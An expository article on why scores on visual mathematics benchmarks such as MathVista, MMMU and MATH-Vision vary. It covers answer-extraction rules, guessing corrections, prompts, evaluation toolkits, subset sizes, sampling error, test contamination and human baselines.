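A model's score can change even when the questions, pictures and replies stay the same. In *Same Outputs, Different Scores*, Hasan and Lwowski (2026) stored the replies of five small open models and scored them under several rules. On a benchmark of industrial inspection photographs, changing the rule shifted one model's accuracy by 22 percentage points. Scores also depend on the prompt, meaning the instructions that come with a question, and on the software that runs the test.

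### Four ways to find the answer

GeoQA solvers write programs, so a computer can check their answers without reading any prose. The solver of Chen and colleagues tries its candidate programs in turn until one gives a listed option. A program also fails if it breaks the grammar, for example by giving an operation too few numbers. If every candidate fails, the solver outputs "no result", which scores zero. The program's result is a number without units, so units don't affect the score.

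On Geometry3K, Inter-GPS chooses the option nearest to the value it computed. This allows for rounding, but it also turns badly wrong results into answers. In the "Find y" triangle, where the options are 18.8, 23.2, 25.9 and 44.0, a result of 90 becomes 44.0, whereas GeoQA's rule would reject 90 and try the next program. Similarly, a solver that mistakenly worked in metres when the options were in centimetres would get 0.259 instead of 25.9 and choose 18.8. If Inter-GPS finds no value within its limit of 100 search steps, it picks an option at random.

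General models reply in prose, so Lu and colleagues score MathVista in three stages.

1. **Generating the reply.** The prompt opens with a hint about the form of the answer, such as an option letter, an integer or a number with one decimal place. The question and any options follow.
2. **Extracting the answer.** GPT-4 receives the reply, along with five worked examples of extraction, and copies out the short answer. From "The correct answer is (B) 8/11", for instance, it should extract B.
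3. **Calculating the score.** A program converts the extracted answer to the required form and compares it with the reference answer.

MathVista stores a unit and a number of decimal places with each item where they apply. The program rounds a free-form number to that many places before comparing it, so 25.89 would match 25.9 if the item specifies one decimal place. A correct amount can still be marked wrong because of its unit. The candy question asks for dollars with two decimals, so 6 cents plus 7 cents should come out as 0.13. A model that replies "13 cents" gets no credit if the extractor copies out 13.

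Lu and colleagues tested the extraction stage on 200 replies and report that GPT-4 extracted more than 99.5% of the answers correctly. Taken literally, this means GPT-4 made no mistakes, since one mistake in 200 would give exactly 99.5%. With only 200 replies, though, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, or 15 of the 1,000 testmini items. The replies also date from 2023, and later models write much longer chains of thought, which may mention several possible answers before the final one.

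For MMMU, Yue and colleagues wrote rules that search a reply for numbers and concluding phrases, rather than using a judge model. If the rules find no valid answer, a free-form question counts as wrong, while a multiple-choice question gets the random pick mentioned earlier. *ESC* (2026), a paper on getting models to correct themselves, still follows this procedure.

In the sample of 150 GPT-4V errors on MMMU, 1% came from answer extraction. That figure can't measure how often the program had to pick an answer at random, because the sample leaves out random picks that happened to be right.

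### Replies with no readable answer

The benchmarks differ most in what they do with a multiple-choice reply that names no option. The last column assumes four options.

| Benchmark | Treatment of the reply | Points per 100 such replies, on average |
|---|---|---|
| GeoQA (Neural Geometric Solver) | Counts as wrong | 0 |
| Geometry3K (Inter-GPS) | Random option | 25 |
| MMMU | Random option | 25 |
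| MathVista | Option with the most similar spelling | Depends on the wording |
| MATH-Vision | Counts as wrong | 0 |

MathVista's program measures similarity by counting the single-character changes needed to turn one text into the other. If a model works out 45.9 for the triangle and names no letter, the nearest option in value is 44.0, but the program chooses 25.9, which differs by only one character. That is the correct option, so the model gets the point. Such cases should be rare, because the extraction stage finds a letter in most replies before the spelling rule is needed.

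Matching by spelling can do more damage without an extraction stage. Hasan and Lwowski give an example from MMAD, the industrial benchmark, where the question was whether a part was defective and the options were "Yes" and "No". The model replied, "The object is a nail." MMAD's program matched this reply to "Yes", the correct answer.

On MMAD, Mistral's Pixtral-12B scored 65.6% with matching by spelling and 44.4% when unreadable replies counted as wrong. Meta's Llama-3.2-11B scored 74.1% and 52.2% under the same two rules. The other three models always gave a clear letter, so their scores were the same under every rule. The effect was smaller on MMMU, about 4 points for Google's Gemma-4-E4B and 9 points for Llama. Gemma's replies to MMMU were unreadable 27% of the time, so random picks among four options should add about 7 points.

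The strict rule isn't accurate either. People read 110 of the unreadable MMAD replies without knowing the correct answers. The model had chosen an option in only 23% of them, yet the spelling rule marked 72% correct. In 17%, the model had given the correct answer in words, such as "No.", and the strict rule marked these wrong. Any single rule therefore mixes up a model's ability to answer with its ability to follow the format.

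Leading models seldom ignore the requested format, so these gaps matter mainly for small open models, the only kind that Hasan and Lwowski tested. But a model that always gives a letter can still be hard to score, because its chain of thought may reject option A before settling on C. For one reasoning model on MMAD, keeping the last letter in each reply instead of the first changed the score by 9.5 points. Most of MMAD's scoring programs keep the last letter, but two keep the first. MMMU's program searches the whole reply, while MMMU-Pro's searches only the text after the last "Answer:".

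Hasan and Lwowski recommend that papers report the share of unreadable replies and the score under at least two rules for handling them. They found that none of the eight benchmark papers they examined reports how many points its rule contributes. Yue and colleagues do say in the MMMU paper that they pick an option at random when a reply is unreadable, but they don't report how this affects scores.

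### What a guess is worth

Of the two geometry solvers of 2021, only Inter-GPS guesses when it can't solve a question, which affects how their scores compare. With ten candidate programs, the Neural Geometric Solver got 60.0% of the GeoQA test questions right and gave no result on 13.5%. If it had guessed on those, it would have got about a quarter of them right and scored 60.0 + 13.5/4 = 63.4%.

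| Candidate programs | Correct | No result | Expected score with guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46.3% | 41.2% | 56.6% |
| 10 | 60.0% | 13.5% | 63.4% |
| 100 | 63.9% | 2.9% | 64.6% |

The rule also changes how much the extra candidates appear to help. Going from one candidate to a hundred adds 17.6 points when the solver may leave questions blank, but only 8.0 points when it guesses.

Under GeoQA's rule, Inter-GPS would score between 43.3% and 57.5%. The reverse calculation gives only a range because Lu and colleagues don't report how many questions it guessed. The upper figure is its reported score, which would stand if it never guessed. The lower figure assumes that every answer it computed was right and that it guessed on the other 56.7% of questions, gaining 14.2 points from those guesses.

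### Correcting a score for guessing

The same reasoning gives a general correction. Suppose a model knows the answer to a share k of the questions and guesses blindly on the rest, where g is the chance level. Its expected score p is

p = k + (1 − k) × g

Solving for k gives

k = (p − g) / (1 − g)

The correction is useful for comparing tests with different chance levels. On a single test it never changes the order of the models, because a higher p always gives a higher k.

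Yue and colleagues tested GPT-4o on the MMMU-Pro questions with the original options and with up to ten. Correcting the two scores with their chance levels, 24.9% and 12.8%, gives:

- Original options: k = (64.7 − 24.9) / (100 − 24.9) = 53.0%
- Up to ten options: k = (54.0 − 12.8) / (100 − 12.8) = 47.2%

The drop in score from adding answer options shrinks from 10.7 points to 5.8, which is the basis for the earlier estimate that fewer lucky guesses explain about half of it.

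*Seeing is Believing, but How Much?* (2025), a study of how well models judge their own confidence, gives newer scores for the same two settings. The corrected columns use the same chance levels.

| Model | Original options | Ten options | Fall | Original, corrected | Ten, corrected | Corrected fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 80.4% | 73.7% | 6.7 | 73.9% | 69.8% | 4.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 73.4% | 65.0% | 8.4 | 64.6% | 59.9% | 4.7 |
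| GPT-4o | 67.8% | 57.7% | 10.1 | 57.1% | 51.5% | 5.6 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 44.9% | 32.7% | 12.2 | 26.6% | 22.8% | 3.8 |

Before the correction for guessing, longer lists of answer choices seem to hurt the weakest model, Qwen2-VL-7B, almost twice as much as the strongest, o3. After it, the two lose about the same number of points, because the difference came from Qwen2-VL-7B's larger number of lucky guesses. Qwen2-VL-7B still loses a larger share of its corrected score, about a seventh compared with about an eighteenth for o3.

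The formula assumes that a model either can solve a question or guesses among all the options with equal probability. If so, adding options to the same questions shouldn't change the share a model can solve. But every corrected score in the table falls when options are added, so the assumption can't be quite true.

When the assumption fails, k can come out too high or too low. On a test with four options per question, where g is 25%, a model that can solve 40% of the questions and rule out two options on each of the others will score 40 + 60/2 = 70% on average. The formula then gives k = 60% instead of 40%. Another model might solve 55% of the questions and make a predictable mistake on the rest, such as using the cosine instead of the sine. If the result of that mistake is always among the options, the model scores 55%, and the formula gives k = 40% instead of 55%. Good exam questions include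 such options on purpose, and the triangle item has one, 18.8.

Tests that mix formats cause a smaller problem. Suppose half the questions have four options and half are free-form, so the overall chance level is 12.5%. A model that can solve 60% of the first half and 20% of the second can solve 40% overall. If it guesses on the rest, it scores 70% and 20%, an average of 45%, which the formula corrects to 37.1%. Correcting each half separately gives the right answer, but readers can't do this when a paper reports only an overall MathVista score.

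### What the prompt changes

Yue and colleagues tested models on MMMU-Pro with two prompts, one asking for the answer directly and one asking for a chain of thought first. With up to ten options, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 42.7% with the direct prompt and 55.0% with the chain-of-thought prompt. The higher score put it first among the models tested, but the lower one would have put it fifth, behind GPT-4o, two versions of Gemini 1.5 Pro and Qwen2-VL-72B.

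Writing out the reasoning helped most in subjects whose questions need several steps. GPT-4o gained 14.5 points in technology and engineering and 8.2 in science, but only 1.6 in art and design. LLaVA-OneVision-72B gained 2.3 points in technology and engineering and lost 17.1 in art and design. Yue and colleagues suggest that some weaker models have trouble following the instructions or keeping to the answer format. If so, part of a prompt's effect on scores comes from extraction, because a model may reach the right answer but write it in a form that the program can't read.

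The published MMMU-Pro results give each model the higher of its scores under two prompts. This avoids penalising a model for a prompt that doesn't suit it, but scores in the same column may come from different prompts. A new model run with only one prompt therefore gets a slightly harder test than the models in the original table.

Developers also write their own prompts. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) prints the ones Alibaba used. For the standard MMMU-Pro questions, Alibaba told the model to select the correct answer from the options. For the vision-only setting, it told the model to identify the problem, solve it and think step by step. The difference between Qwen3-VL's scores in the two settings therefore reflects a change in prompt as well as layout. For MathVista, MATH-Vision and MathVerse, the template contains only the picture and the question.

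Two groups can get different scores for the same model even when both use chain-of-thought prompts. *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?* reports GPT-4o scores 3 to 4 points higher than those Yue and colleagues report for the same three MMMU-Pro settings. Its scores for Qwen2-VL-7B are 1.7 and 1.4 points lower in the two standard settings and 0.5 points higher in the vision-only one. With up to ten options, GPT-4o leads Qwen2-VL-7B by 25.0 points in *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?* and by 19.9 in Yue and colleagues' results.

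### One model, several toolkits

Most research groups don't write their own scoring programs but use a toolkit that runs many benchmarks, such as VLMEvalKit or lmms-eval. Each toolkit has its own prompts and rules. In *A Composable Evaluation System for Reproducible Omni-Modal Foundation Model Evaluation*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) ran the same models through both toolkits, first with each toolkit's own prompts and then with a uniform prompt that prescribes no answer format, which makes four set-ups. They also had a small judge model compare every reply with the reference answer. The table gives the lowest and highest scores of Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, an Alibaba model.

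| Benchmark | Toolkits' own scoring | Judge model |
|---|---|---|
| POPE (yes-or-no questions about objects in photographs) | 0.0–88.4% | 87.1–91.5% |
| OCRBench (reading text in pictures) | 25.2–83.2% | 84.8–86.0% |
| MMStar (general multiple choice) | 47.9–62.7% | 48.0–62.3% |
| RealWorldQA (everyday scenes) | 69.2–69.9% | 69.3–70.1% |

On POPE, the model scored zero in lmms-eval with the uniform prompt, but the judge accepted 87.1% of its replies. The model was mostly right, but the scoring rule couldn't recognise its answers. On MMStar, the lowest score came from the same set-up, but the judge's score was just as low, so the replies themselves must have been worse. None of these four benchmarks is a mathematics test. A swing of 88 points is extreme enough that anyone would notice it, but smaller differences, like the 15 points on MMStar, could be mistaken for differences between models.

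Judge models reduce the scoring errors caused by awkward answer formats but make mistakes of their own. The judge built by Lee and colleagues was right on 85.0% of 1,566 replies that people had checked, and GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 were right on about 90%. The figure for MathVista's extraction is much higher, at 99.5%, but copying out an answer is easier than deciding whether two answers mean the same thing.

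Scores also depend on which model acts as judge. *Automated Generation of Challenging Multiple-Choice Questions for Vision Language Model Evaluation* (2025) had two versions of GPT-4o grade the same long replies from 12 models. The newer version's scores were consistently 6% higher, although both ranked the models in the same order. *CLBench-V* (2026) compared several judges on open-ended tasks, and the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL gave the highest average score while the 32-billion-parameter version gave the lowest. The effect is probably smaller on mathematics benchmarks, because short numerical answers leave a judge less room for interpretation. But partial credit for reasoning, as in MathVerse's step score, still depends on the judge's interpretation.

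Toolkits may also change a benchmark's format. MindSpeed MM, a toolkit for training and testing multimodal models, grades MMMU's free-form questions as a choice between two options, the reference answer and "Other Answers". If a toolkit did this and also picked an option at random when a reply was unreadable, an unreadable reply to one of these questions would get half credit on average, whereas the official rule gives it none. In the validation set, 53 of the 900 questions are free-form, so the difference could be at most about 3 percentage points. FlagEvalMM, another toolkit, uses the official MMMU scoring code with changes meant to make it more robust.

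*MMVistaReason* (2026) uses the VLMEvalKit toolkit but replaces its exact matching with a judge model. A reply counts as wrong if it reaches no valid final answer within 16,384 tokens (words or pieces of words). This limit could cut off models that reason at great length on questions they would eventually solve.

*Knowing the Answer Isn't Enough* (2025), a paper on faulty reasoning in multimodal models, also uses VLMEvalKit. It adapts the answer extraction to each model's output format, which is sensible because it stops a model from losing points over its format. It takes the scores of the models it compares against from the OpenVLM leaderboard, a public ranking based on the same toolkit. But those scores come from separate runs, so a small lead over them could come from the extraction rather than from better reasoning.

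## Which questions were asked: subsets, reused items and sampling error

Two papers can report different scores for the same model, even with the same prompt and scoring rule, because they used different questions. Most of these benchmarks come in more than one size, and results tables often give only the benchmark's name, not the version used. Chance also affects a score from 300 questions much more than one from 3,000.

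### One name, several tests

MathVista has sets of 1,000 and 5,141 questions, MATH-Vision has sets of 304 and 3,040, and MMMU has sets of 150, 900 and 10,500.

Three recent papers chose very differently among these. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Re-ranking Reasoning Context with Tree Search Makes Large Vision-Language Models Stronger*, gave models solved examples to consult before each question. Wen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Innovator-VL*, introduced an 8-billion-parameter model for scientific tasks. Sun, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *DeepVision-103K*, compiled a set of training questions and tested models trained on it. (They are not the group behind *Guided Verifier*.)

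| | Yang and colleagues | Wen and colleagues | Sun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| MathVista | Not run | 1,000 (testmini) | Not run |
| MATH-Vision | 304 | 304 and 3,040, reported separately | 3,040 |
| MathVerse | Not run | 3,940 (five versions of 788 problems) | 788 (one vision version) |
| MMMU | 150 (development) | 900 (validation) | 900 (validation) |
| MMMU-Pro | Not run | 1,730, standard setting only | 1,730, labelled "full" |

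The MathVerse figure for Wen and colleagues is inferred, because the row in their results table is labelled only "MathVerse (Mini)". All nine percentages in that row correspond to whole numbers of correct answers out of 3,940, but not out of 788 or 4,728. A total of 3,940 matches the "All" score of Zhang and colleagues, which averages the five versions with pictures but not the text-only one. Other papers use different subsets. *More Thought, Less Accuracy?* (2025), for example, reports only the vision-only version.

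The choice of which versions of the problems are counted can change a MathVerse score more than most improvements in models do. Based on figures in *Guided Verifier*, Claude 4 Sonnet scored 18.5% on the vision-only version and averaged 40.5% on the three vision versions, 49.9% on the five versions with pictures and 52.6% on all six.

A paper that runs only the standard setting of MMMU-Pro usually reports a higher score than the official average of the standard and vision-only settings. Sun and colleagues use the label "full", which doesn't specify the setting. They report 67.7% for Qwen3-VL-8B on both MMMU and MMMU-Pro, whereas GPT-4o scored 15 points lower on standard MMMU-Pro than on MMMU, so they may have used MMMU's original answer options instead of MMMU-Pro's longer lists.

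Even a named subset can differ between papers. *ESC* counts 857 questions in the MMMU validation set, 43 fewer than the official 900. A model that scores 60% on those 857 could score anywhere from 57.1% to 61.9% on the full set, depending on its answers to the other 43.

Some papers also use part of a benchmark to help the model with the rest. For each of the 304 MATH-Vision questions, Yang and colleagues retrieved three solved examples from the other 2,736. For the 150 MMMU development questions, they drew examples from the 900 validation questions. *M2Note* (2026) builds a notebook from the development questions and tests the model with it on the validation questions. Yang and colleagues never used a test question as its own example, but their examples come from the same contests and textbooks as the test questions. These scores can be compared with others obtained with similar help, but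 not with a model's ordinary MMMU or MATH-Vision score.

### How much luck can change a score

The questions in a benchmark are a sample of all the similar questions that its makers could have chosen. Another sample would have given a somewhat different score. The standard error measures the typical size of that difference:

Standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

If a model scores a fraction p on n questions, the standard error of its score is √(p(1 − p)/n). About 95% of samples give a score within 1.96 standard errors of the model's true accuracy. A model that scores 60% on 304 questions has a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 304) = 2.8 percentage points, so its 95% range is plus or minus 5.5 points. A model that scores 85% on 1,000 questions has a standard error of 1.1 points and a range of plus or minus 2.2.

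| Questions | Example | 95% range at a score of 60% | 95% range at a score of 85% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | MMMU development | ±7.8 | ±5.7 |
| 304 | MATH-Vision testmini | ±5.5 | ±4.0 |
| 788 | One MathVerse version | ±3.4 | ±2.5 |
| 900 | MMMU validation | ±3.2 | ±2.3 |
| 1,000 | MathVista testmini | ±3.0 | ±2.2 |
| 1,730 | MMMU-Pro, one setting | ±2.3 | ±1.7 |
| 3,040 | MATH-Vision | ±1.7 | ±1.3 |
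| 10,500 | MMMU test | ±0.9 | ±0.7 |

The formula assumes that the questions are independent, but the five MathVerse versions of a problem are not. A model that can't solve a problem in one version will probably fail it in the others too. With n = 3,940, the formula gives a range of ±1.5 points at 60% accuracy. If a model always got all five versions right or all five wrong, the effective sample would be 788 questions and the range would be ±3.4 points. With a correlation of 0.5 between versions, the range is about ±2.6 points.

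Wen and colleagues report 30.6% for Qwen3-VL-8B on the full MATH-Vision set, while Sun and colleagues report 51.4% for its instruction-tuned version on the same 3,040 questions. *H-OPD* lists 45.4% for that version. Sampling error can't explain the 21-point gap between the first two scores because the questions were identical, so the gap must come from the set-up. Wen and colleagues used lmms-eval and always took the model's most likely next word, while Sun and colleagues used the developers' recommended decoding settings and allowed very long replies.

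### A ranking on 304 questions and on 3,040

Wen and colleagues tested nine models on both versions of MATH-Vision, which shows what a small subset does to a ranking.

| Model | 304 questions | Rank | 3,040 questions | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Innovator-VL-8B-Thinking | 37.5% | 1 | 34.6% | 1 |
| MiMo-VL-7B-RL | 36.5% | 2 | 29.8% | 5 |
| MiMo-VL-7B-SFT | 33.9% | 3 | 33.0% | 2 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 30.3% | 4 | 27.1% | 6 |
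| Qwen3-VL-8B | 29.6% | 5 | 30.6% | 4 |
| Innovator-VL-8B-Instruct | 29.0% | 6 | 31.3% | 3 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 26.6% | 7 | 24.1% | 7 |
| Intern-S1-mini | 24.0% | 8 | 22.8% | 9 |
| MiniCPM-V 4.5 | 18.8% | 9 | 23.7% | 8 |

The 95% margin of error is about ±5 points for scores in the first column and ±1.6 for those in the second. On the 304 questions, first and sixth place are 8.5 points apart, which is only slightly more than the uncertainty in the difference.

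The two MiMo models, from Xiaomi, are the clearest case. Only the RL version had further training by reinforcement learning, in which a model gets rewards for correct answers. This training seemed to help on the subset, where the RL version led the SFT version by 2.6 points (8 questions), but to hurt on the full set, where it trailed by 3.2 points (98 questions).

The changes between the two columns are roughly what chance would produce. Seven of the nine are under 5 points and fall inside the 95% range. MiniCPM-V's 5.0 points is just outside it, and MiMo-VL-7B-RL's 6.7 points is clearly outside. With nine models, one outlier that large is not very surprising. The subset is useful for a quick check, but the full set gives a much better ranking.

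### Comparing two models on the same questions

When two models have answered the same questions, the ranges for their individual scores are only a rough guide to comparing them. Models tend to get the same questions wrong, so an unusually hard selection lowers both scores, and much of that effect cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, therefore recommends a paired test, which compares the models question by question.

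Yang and colleagues tested Qwen2-VL-7B on the 304 MATH-Vision questions. It scored 24.67% (75 correct) when given the most similar solved examples, and 28.95% (88 correct) when their method selected and ordered the examples. They call the second score a new state of the art. The difference is 13 questions.

Treating the two scores as separate samples gives a lead of 4.3 points with a 95% range of ±7.0, which includes zero. A paired test looks only at the questions where one method was right and the other wrong. If the two methods were equally good, each of these questions would be like a coin toss. The same lead of 13 can come from very different patterns:

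- The new method wins 20 of these questions and loses 7. A split at least this uneven would happen by luck about 2% of the time, so the lead is probably real.
- The new method wins 53 and loses 40. A split at least this uneven would happen about 21% of the time, so the lead may well be luck.

A reader needs the results for each question, not just the two percentages, to tell which pattern occurred. Of the 150 MMMU questions, the method answered only three more correctly than plain Qwen2-VL-7B.

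A small lead is stronger evidence when it recurs across benchmarks. *H-OPD* trains a small model to imitate two larger ones. With a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model, its method beat a rival training method by 0.7 points on MathVista (77.9% to 77.2%) and also led on 9 of the other 10 benchmarks. If the benchmarks are independent, two equally good models would produce a split at least as uneven as 10 to 1 about 1% of the time. This is fairly good evidence that one trained model is better than the other, but weaker evidence about the training methods, because a second training run of either could turn out differently.

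### The same problems under different names

Zhang and colleagues took 1,376 of the 2,612 MathVerse problems from older sets: 750 from GeoQA, 507 from Geometry3K and 119 from GEOS, nearly two-thirds of all GEOS questions. MathVista also draws on GEOS and Geometry3K, and HC-M3D draws on GeoQA and MathVista. *What MLLMs Learn about When they Learn about Multimodal Reasoning* (2025) describes Geometry3K as a subset of FormalGeo7K, so the same problem could count towards a model's score on Geometry3K, FormalGeo7K, MathVista and MathVerse.

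Good results on several of these benchmarks are weaker evidence than good results on several unrelated ones, as is also the case with Geometry3K and PGPS9K. MATH-Vision is a better second test because its problems come from competitions.

The overlap matters more when a model has trained on the older sets. A developer can legitimately train on Geometry3K's training questions and report a score on its test questions. But if another benchmark reused some of those training questions, the model's score on that benchmark partly reflects memorization.

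Zhang and colleagues seem to have avoided this by drawing on the older sets' test questions. MathVerse's 119 GEOS problems match the total of the 64 practice and 55 official questions outside GEOS's training part. Its 750 problems from GeoQA are just short of that set's 754 test questions, and its 507 from Geometry3K would fit within that set's 601. If so, a model trained only on the official training parts has not seen these problems, although it has seen many like them. A model trained on the complete sets has seen about half of MathVerse, in some version. A model could also see these problems by training on a larger collection that divides them differently, where a Geometry3K test question might be a training question. *What MLLMs Learn about When they Learn about Multimodal Reasoning* cites reused diagrams as a reason MathVerse is vulnerable to leaked data and to models' familiarity with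 its problems.

Lu and colleagues keep the answers to 5,141 MathVista questions private, but this offers little protection against models having trained on the answers, because most of the questions come from public datasets, many of which publish their answers. At most 736 of the questions are new ones that Lu and colleagues wrote themselves.

### What happens when a model trains on test questions

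Sun and colleagues report a case where reused questions probably raised a score. They trained the same 7-billion-parameter MiMo model separately on four datasets and tested each version on M³CoT, a benchmark of multi-step questions. The original model scored 70.0%. Three of the datasets raised this to between 70.2% and 72.6%, and the fourth, OpenMMReasoner, raised it to 78.2%. Sun and colleagues attribute the high score to OpenMMReasoner's inclusion of ViRL-39K, a collection that includes M³CoT. If ViRL-39K took only M³CoT's training part, the model was trained on similar questions but not on the test questions. In either case, checking only the datasets that went directly into OpenMMReasoner would not reveal the connection.

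Park, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Contamination Detection for VLMs using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbations*, measured the effect by deliberately contaminating two open models, training them on the questions and answers of MMStar, a general multiple-choice benchmark. The table shows results for one of them, Qwen2-VL-7B, when they updated only its language component. Each figure covers the nearly 500 questions with a usable altered picture.

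| Times the model saw each test question | Original pictures | Altered pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62.0% | 78.2% |
| 1 | 89.9% | 60.4% |
| 2 | 98.0% | 55.0% |
| 3 | 99.0% | 56.0% |

Seeing each question once added 28 points. Park and colleagues made the altered pictures by choosing a different option as the correct answer and having an image generator redraw the picture to match. In a similar test with road photographs, they changed, for example, the number on a speed-limit sign. The clean model's score of 78.2% shows that the altered questions were easier, so a model that does worse on them than on the originals is probably remembering answers.

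Two common checks were less reliable. One is to rotate the answer options and give credit only if the model is right in every order. The model that had seen each question three times still scored 92.7%, evidently because it had learned the content of the right answer and not just its letter. The other check is to withhold the pictures, since a model that remembers the answers should do well without them. But LLaVA-v1.5-7B, the second model, scored 19.4% without pictures before the contamination and 8.7% after seeing each question three times, so this check makes the contaminated model look cleaner than the original.

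None of this shows that any public model is contaminated, and MMStar is only partly about mathematics. The method is also harder to apply to geometry, because image generators often fail to draw text and complex shapes correctly. The redrawn diagrams in HC-M3D and the programmed ones in DynaMath serve the same purpose.

Another option is to search the training data directly, but a match doesn't prove that a benchmark question was in it. *Dynamic Multimodal Evaluation with Flexible Complexity by Vision-Language Bootstrapping* (2024) compared general image benchmarks with LAION, a large public collection of captioned web images. For benchmark images that also appeared in LAION, it reports text contamination rates of 65% to 96%, depending on the benchmark. The rates were still 40% to 70% after the questions were rewritten into new ones. The new questions can't have been in LAION, so the measure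 must also count loose similarity between texts.

### Wrong reference answers

A model can also lose points for a correct answer when the question is defective. Yuan and colleagues found that none of 12 models answered 695 of their 23,250 questions correctly. Human checks found that 27.8% of these 695, or about 193, were defective. The other 500 or so seem to be truly hard.

The audit's broader search started from the 8,831 questions that had passed the two earlier filters. Simple rules flagged suspicious questions, five models voted on each, and people made the final decision. This removed 1,569 questions, or 18%. The removed questions include ambiguous ones and ones where the scoring program could not recognise correct replies, so 18% is not the share with wrong answers. The earlier filters had also removed thousands of easy questions that were probably sound. The figure covers all 18 benchmarks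 in the audit, so it gives no separate error rate for MathVista or MATH-Vision.

Studies of other benchmarks suggest that error rates vary widely. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, gave questions from 15 older benchmarks to several leading models and read every question that at least one model got wrong. They found errors in about 5% of GSM8K, a set of school word problems without pictures. In VQA v2.0, which asks about photographs, they rejected 352 of 600 questions, including one that asks whether a baby is wearing socks, which the photograph doesn't show. These counts are minimums, because the method misses a faulty question if every model's answer matches the key.

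School questions collected from the web can contain many errors before anyone cleans them. Sun and colleagues used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to check 99,000 training questions for garbled text, mismatched pictures and wrong answers, and discarded 22,000. Gemini wrongly flagged some of those. The benchmarks had human checkers, so their error rates should be far lower, but several draw on similar sources.

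A few wrong reference answers hardly matter while scores are low, but they matter more as scores rise. Suppose 30 of the 1,000 MathVista testmini questions have a wrong reference answer, and a model loses the point on all of them. They account for 30 of its 300 errors if it scores 70%, but 30 of its 50 errors if it scores 95%. Even a model that answered every question correctly would score only 97%. A one-point lead between two models scoring near 95% is 10 questions, which could easily come from the faulty ones.

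Faulty questions affect the ranking of models less when their scores are far apart. Yuan and colleagues ranked 27 models on the full pool and again on the 7,262 questions that remained after all their filters, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.98, where 1 means an identical order. The models ranged from one with 2 billion parameters to the leading commercial systems, so the high correlation is weak evidence about the order of two models within a point of each other.

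Known errors in the reference answers can also help detect contamination. A model that solves a problem correctly should give a different answer from a wrong key. If it matches the wrong key on many such questions, more often than guessing or a common mistake would explain, it has probably seen the answers.

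## Human baselines and reported scores from 2023 to 2026

When developers say that a model has reached human level on a benchmark, they are comparing its score with a human baseline, the score of a group of people on the same questions. Baselines for visual mathematics benchmarks range from 57% to 92%. Some of that variation is due to the difficulty of the questions, but much of it is due to who the people were and how much time and help they had.

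### Who took the tests

| Benchmark | People | Conditions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GeoQA | Ten students from the top 1% in the national university entrance exam | Two minutes per question | 92.3% |
| Geometry3K | Crowd workers with at least a high-school diploma | Ten questions in 25 minutes | 56.9% |
| Geometry3K | Dozens of science and engineering graduates | – | 90.9% |
| MathVista | Crowd workers with at least a high-school diploma | Seven questions in 20 minutes | 60.3% |
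| MATH-Vision | 100 people with at least a high-school education | – | 68.8% |
| MathVerse | Ten college students | No written reasoning | 61.4–71.2% with the diagram, depending on the version |
| MMMU | 90 college seniors, each in their own subject | Textbooks but no internet | 76.2% (worst), 82.6% (middle), 88.6% (best) |

Human baselines depend heavily on who takes the test, most clearly in geometry. Lu and colleagues report that crowd workers got 48.4% on MathVista's geometry task, which draws partly on Geometry3K and an extension of GeoQA. The students recruited by Chen and colleagues got 92.3% on GeoQA. Whether a model that scored 70% on school geometry would outperform humans therefore depends on which group it is compared with.

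Geometry3K has baselines from both crowd workers and graduates on the same test questions, so the questions can't explain the 34-point gap between them. Crowd workers who spent less than seven minutes on the ten questions, or less than ten seconds on any one of them, were excluded. The rest scored 56.9% on a test with four options. Corrected for guessing, that is about 43%, compared with 88% for the graduates.

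For MathVista, Lu and colleagues gave each testmini question to five workers, who needed a good record on the platform and had to pass two simple arithmetic questions. The workers got 70.4% of the elementary-school questions right, 58.2% of the high-school ones and 52.6% of the college ones. Adults with a diploma should not miss three in ten elementary-school questions, so some of them probably hurried, and some of the questions may be faulty or unclear. The overall human score of 60.3% is what paid workers achieve in about three minutes per question. Careful people who are good at mathematics would surely do better, but MathVista has no baseline for them.

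### The best of three students

The MMMU baseline is much more demanding. Yue and colleagues recruited three college seniors for each of the 30 subjects, and each answered all 30 validation questions in their subject. Nobody answered all 900 questions, so each of the three overall scores must combine results from 30 people. The "best" score is most likely the average of the top student's score in each subject, and no one person could be expected to match it in everything from music to mechanical engineering.

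Luck may also account for much of the gap between the worst and the best scores. Suppose the three students in each subject were equally good and had an 82.6% chance of answering each question correctly. A score on 30 questions then has a standard error of √(0.826 × 0.174 / 30) = 6.9 points. On average, the best of three such scores is 0.85 standard errors above the mean and the worst is 0.85 below. The expected best and worst scores are therefore 88.5% and 76.7%, close to the published 88.6% and 76.2%.

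Questions vary in difficulty, which reduces the differences expected from chance, so some of the gap between students' scores is probably real. The middle score, 82.6%, is still a safer baseline than the best.

### What "above human level" has meant

Models passed these baselines at very different times. Inter-GPS scored 57.5% on Geometry3K in 2021, compared with 56.9% for the crowd workers, a difference of about four questions out of 601. The graduates scored 33 points higher than Inter-GPS.

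In 2023, GPT-4V trailed crowd workers on MathVista by 10.4 points overall, but it scored higher than they did in geometry (50.5% to 48.4%) and on textbook questions (65.2% to 63.2%). It was furthest behind on questions about photographs, where it scored 38.0% and they scored 55.9%. Gemini 1.5 Pro passed the crowd workers' overall score in 2024 with 63.9%. GPT-5 passed the middle human score on MMMU in August 2025, and the best models passed the human average on MATH-Vision that year.

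"Above human level" therefore means something different for each benchmark:

- **MathVista:** better than a crowd worker with a high-school diploma.
- **MATH-Vision:** better than the average of 100 adults, many of whom may not have studied mathematics for years.
- **MathVerse:** better than a college student who has to work without writing out the steps.
- **Geometry3K:** better than either a crowd worker or a science graduate, depending on which baseline a paper quotes.
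- **GeoQA:** better than some of the country's strongest students, but on middle-school questions and under time pressure.
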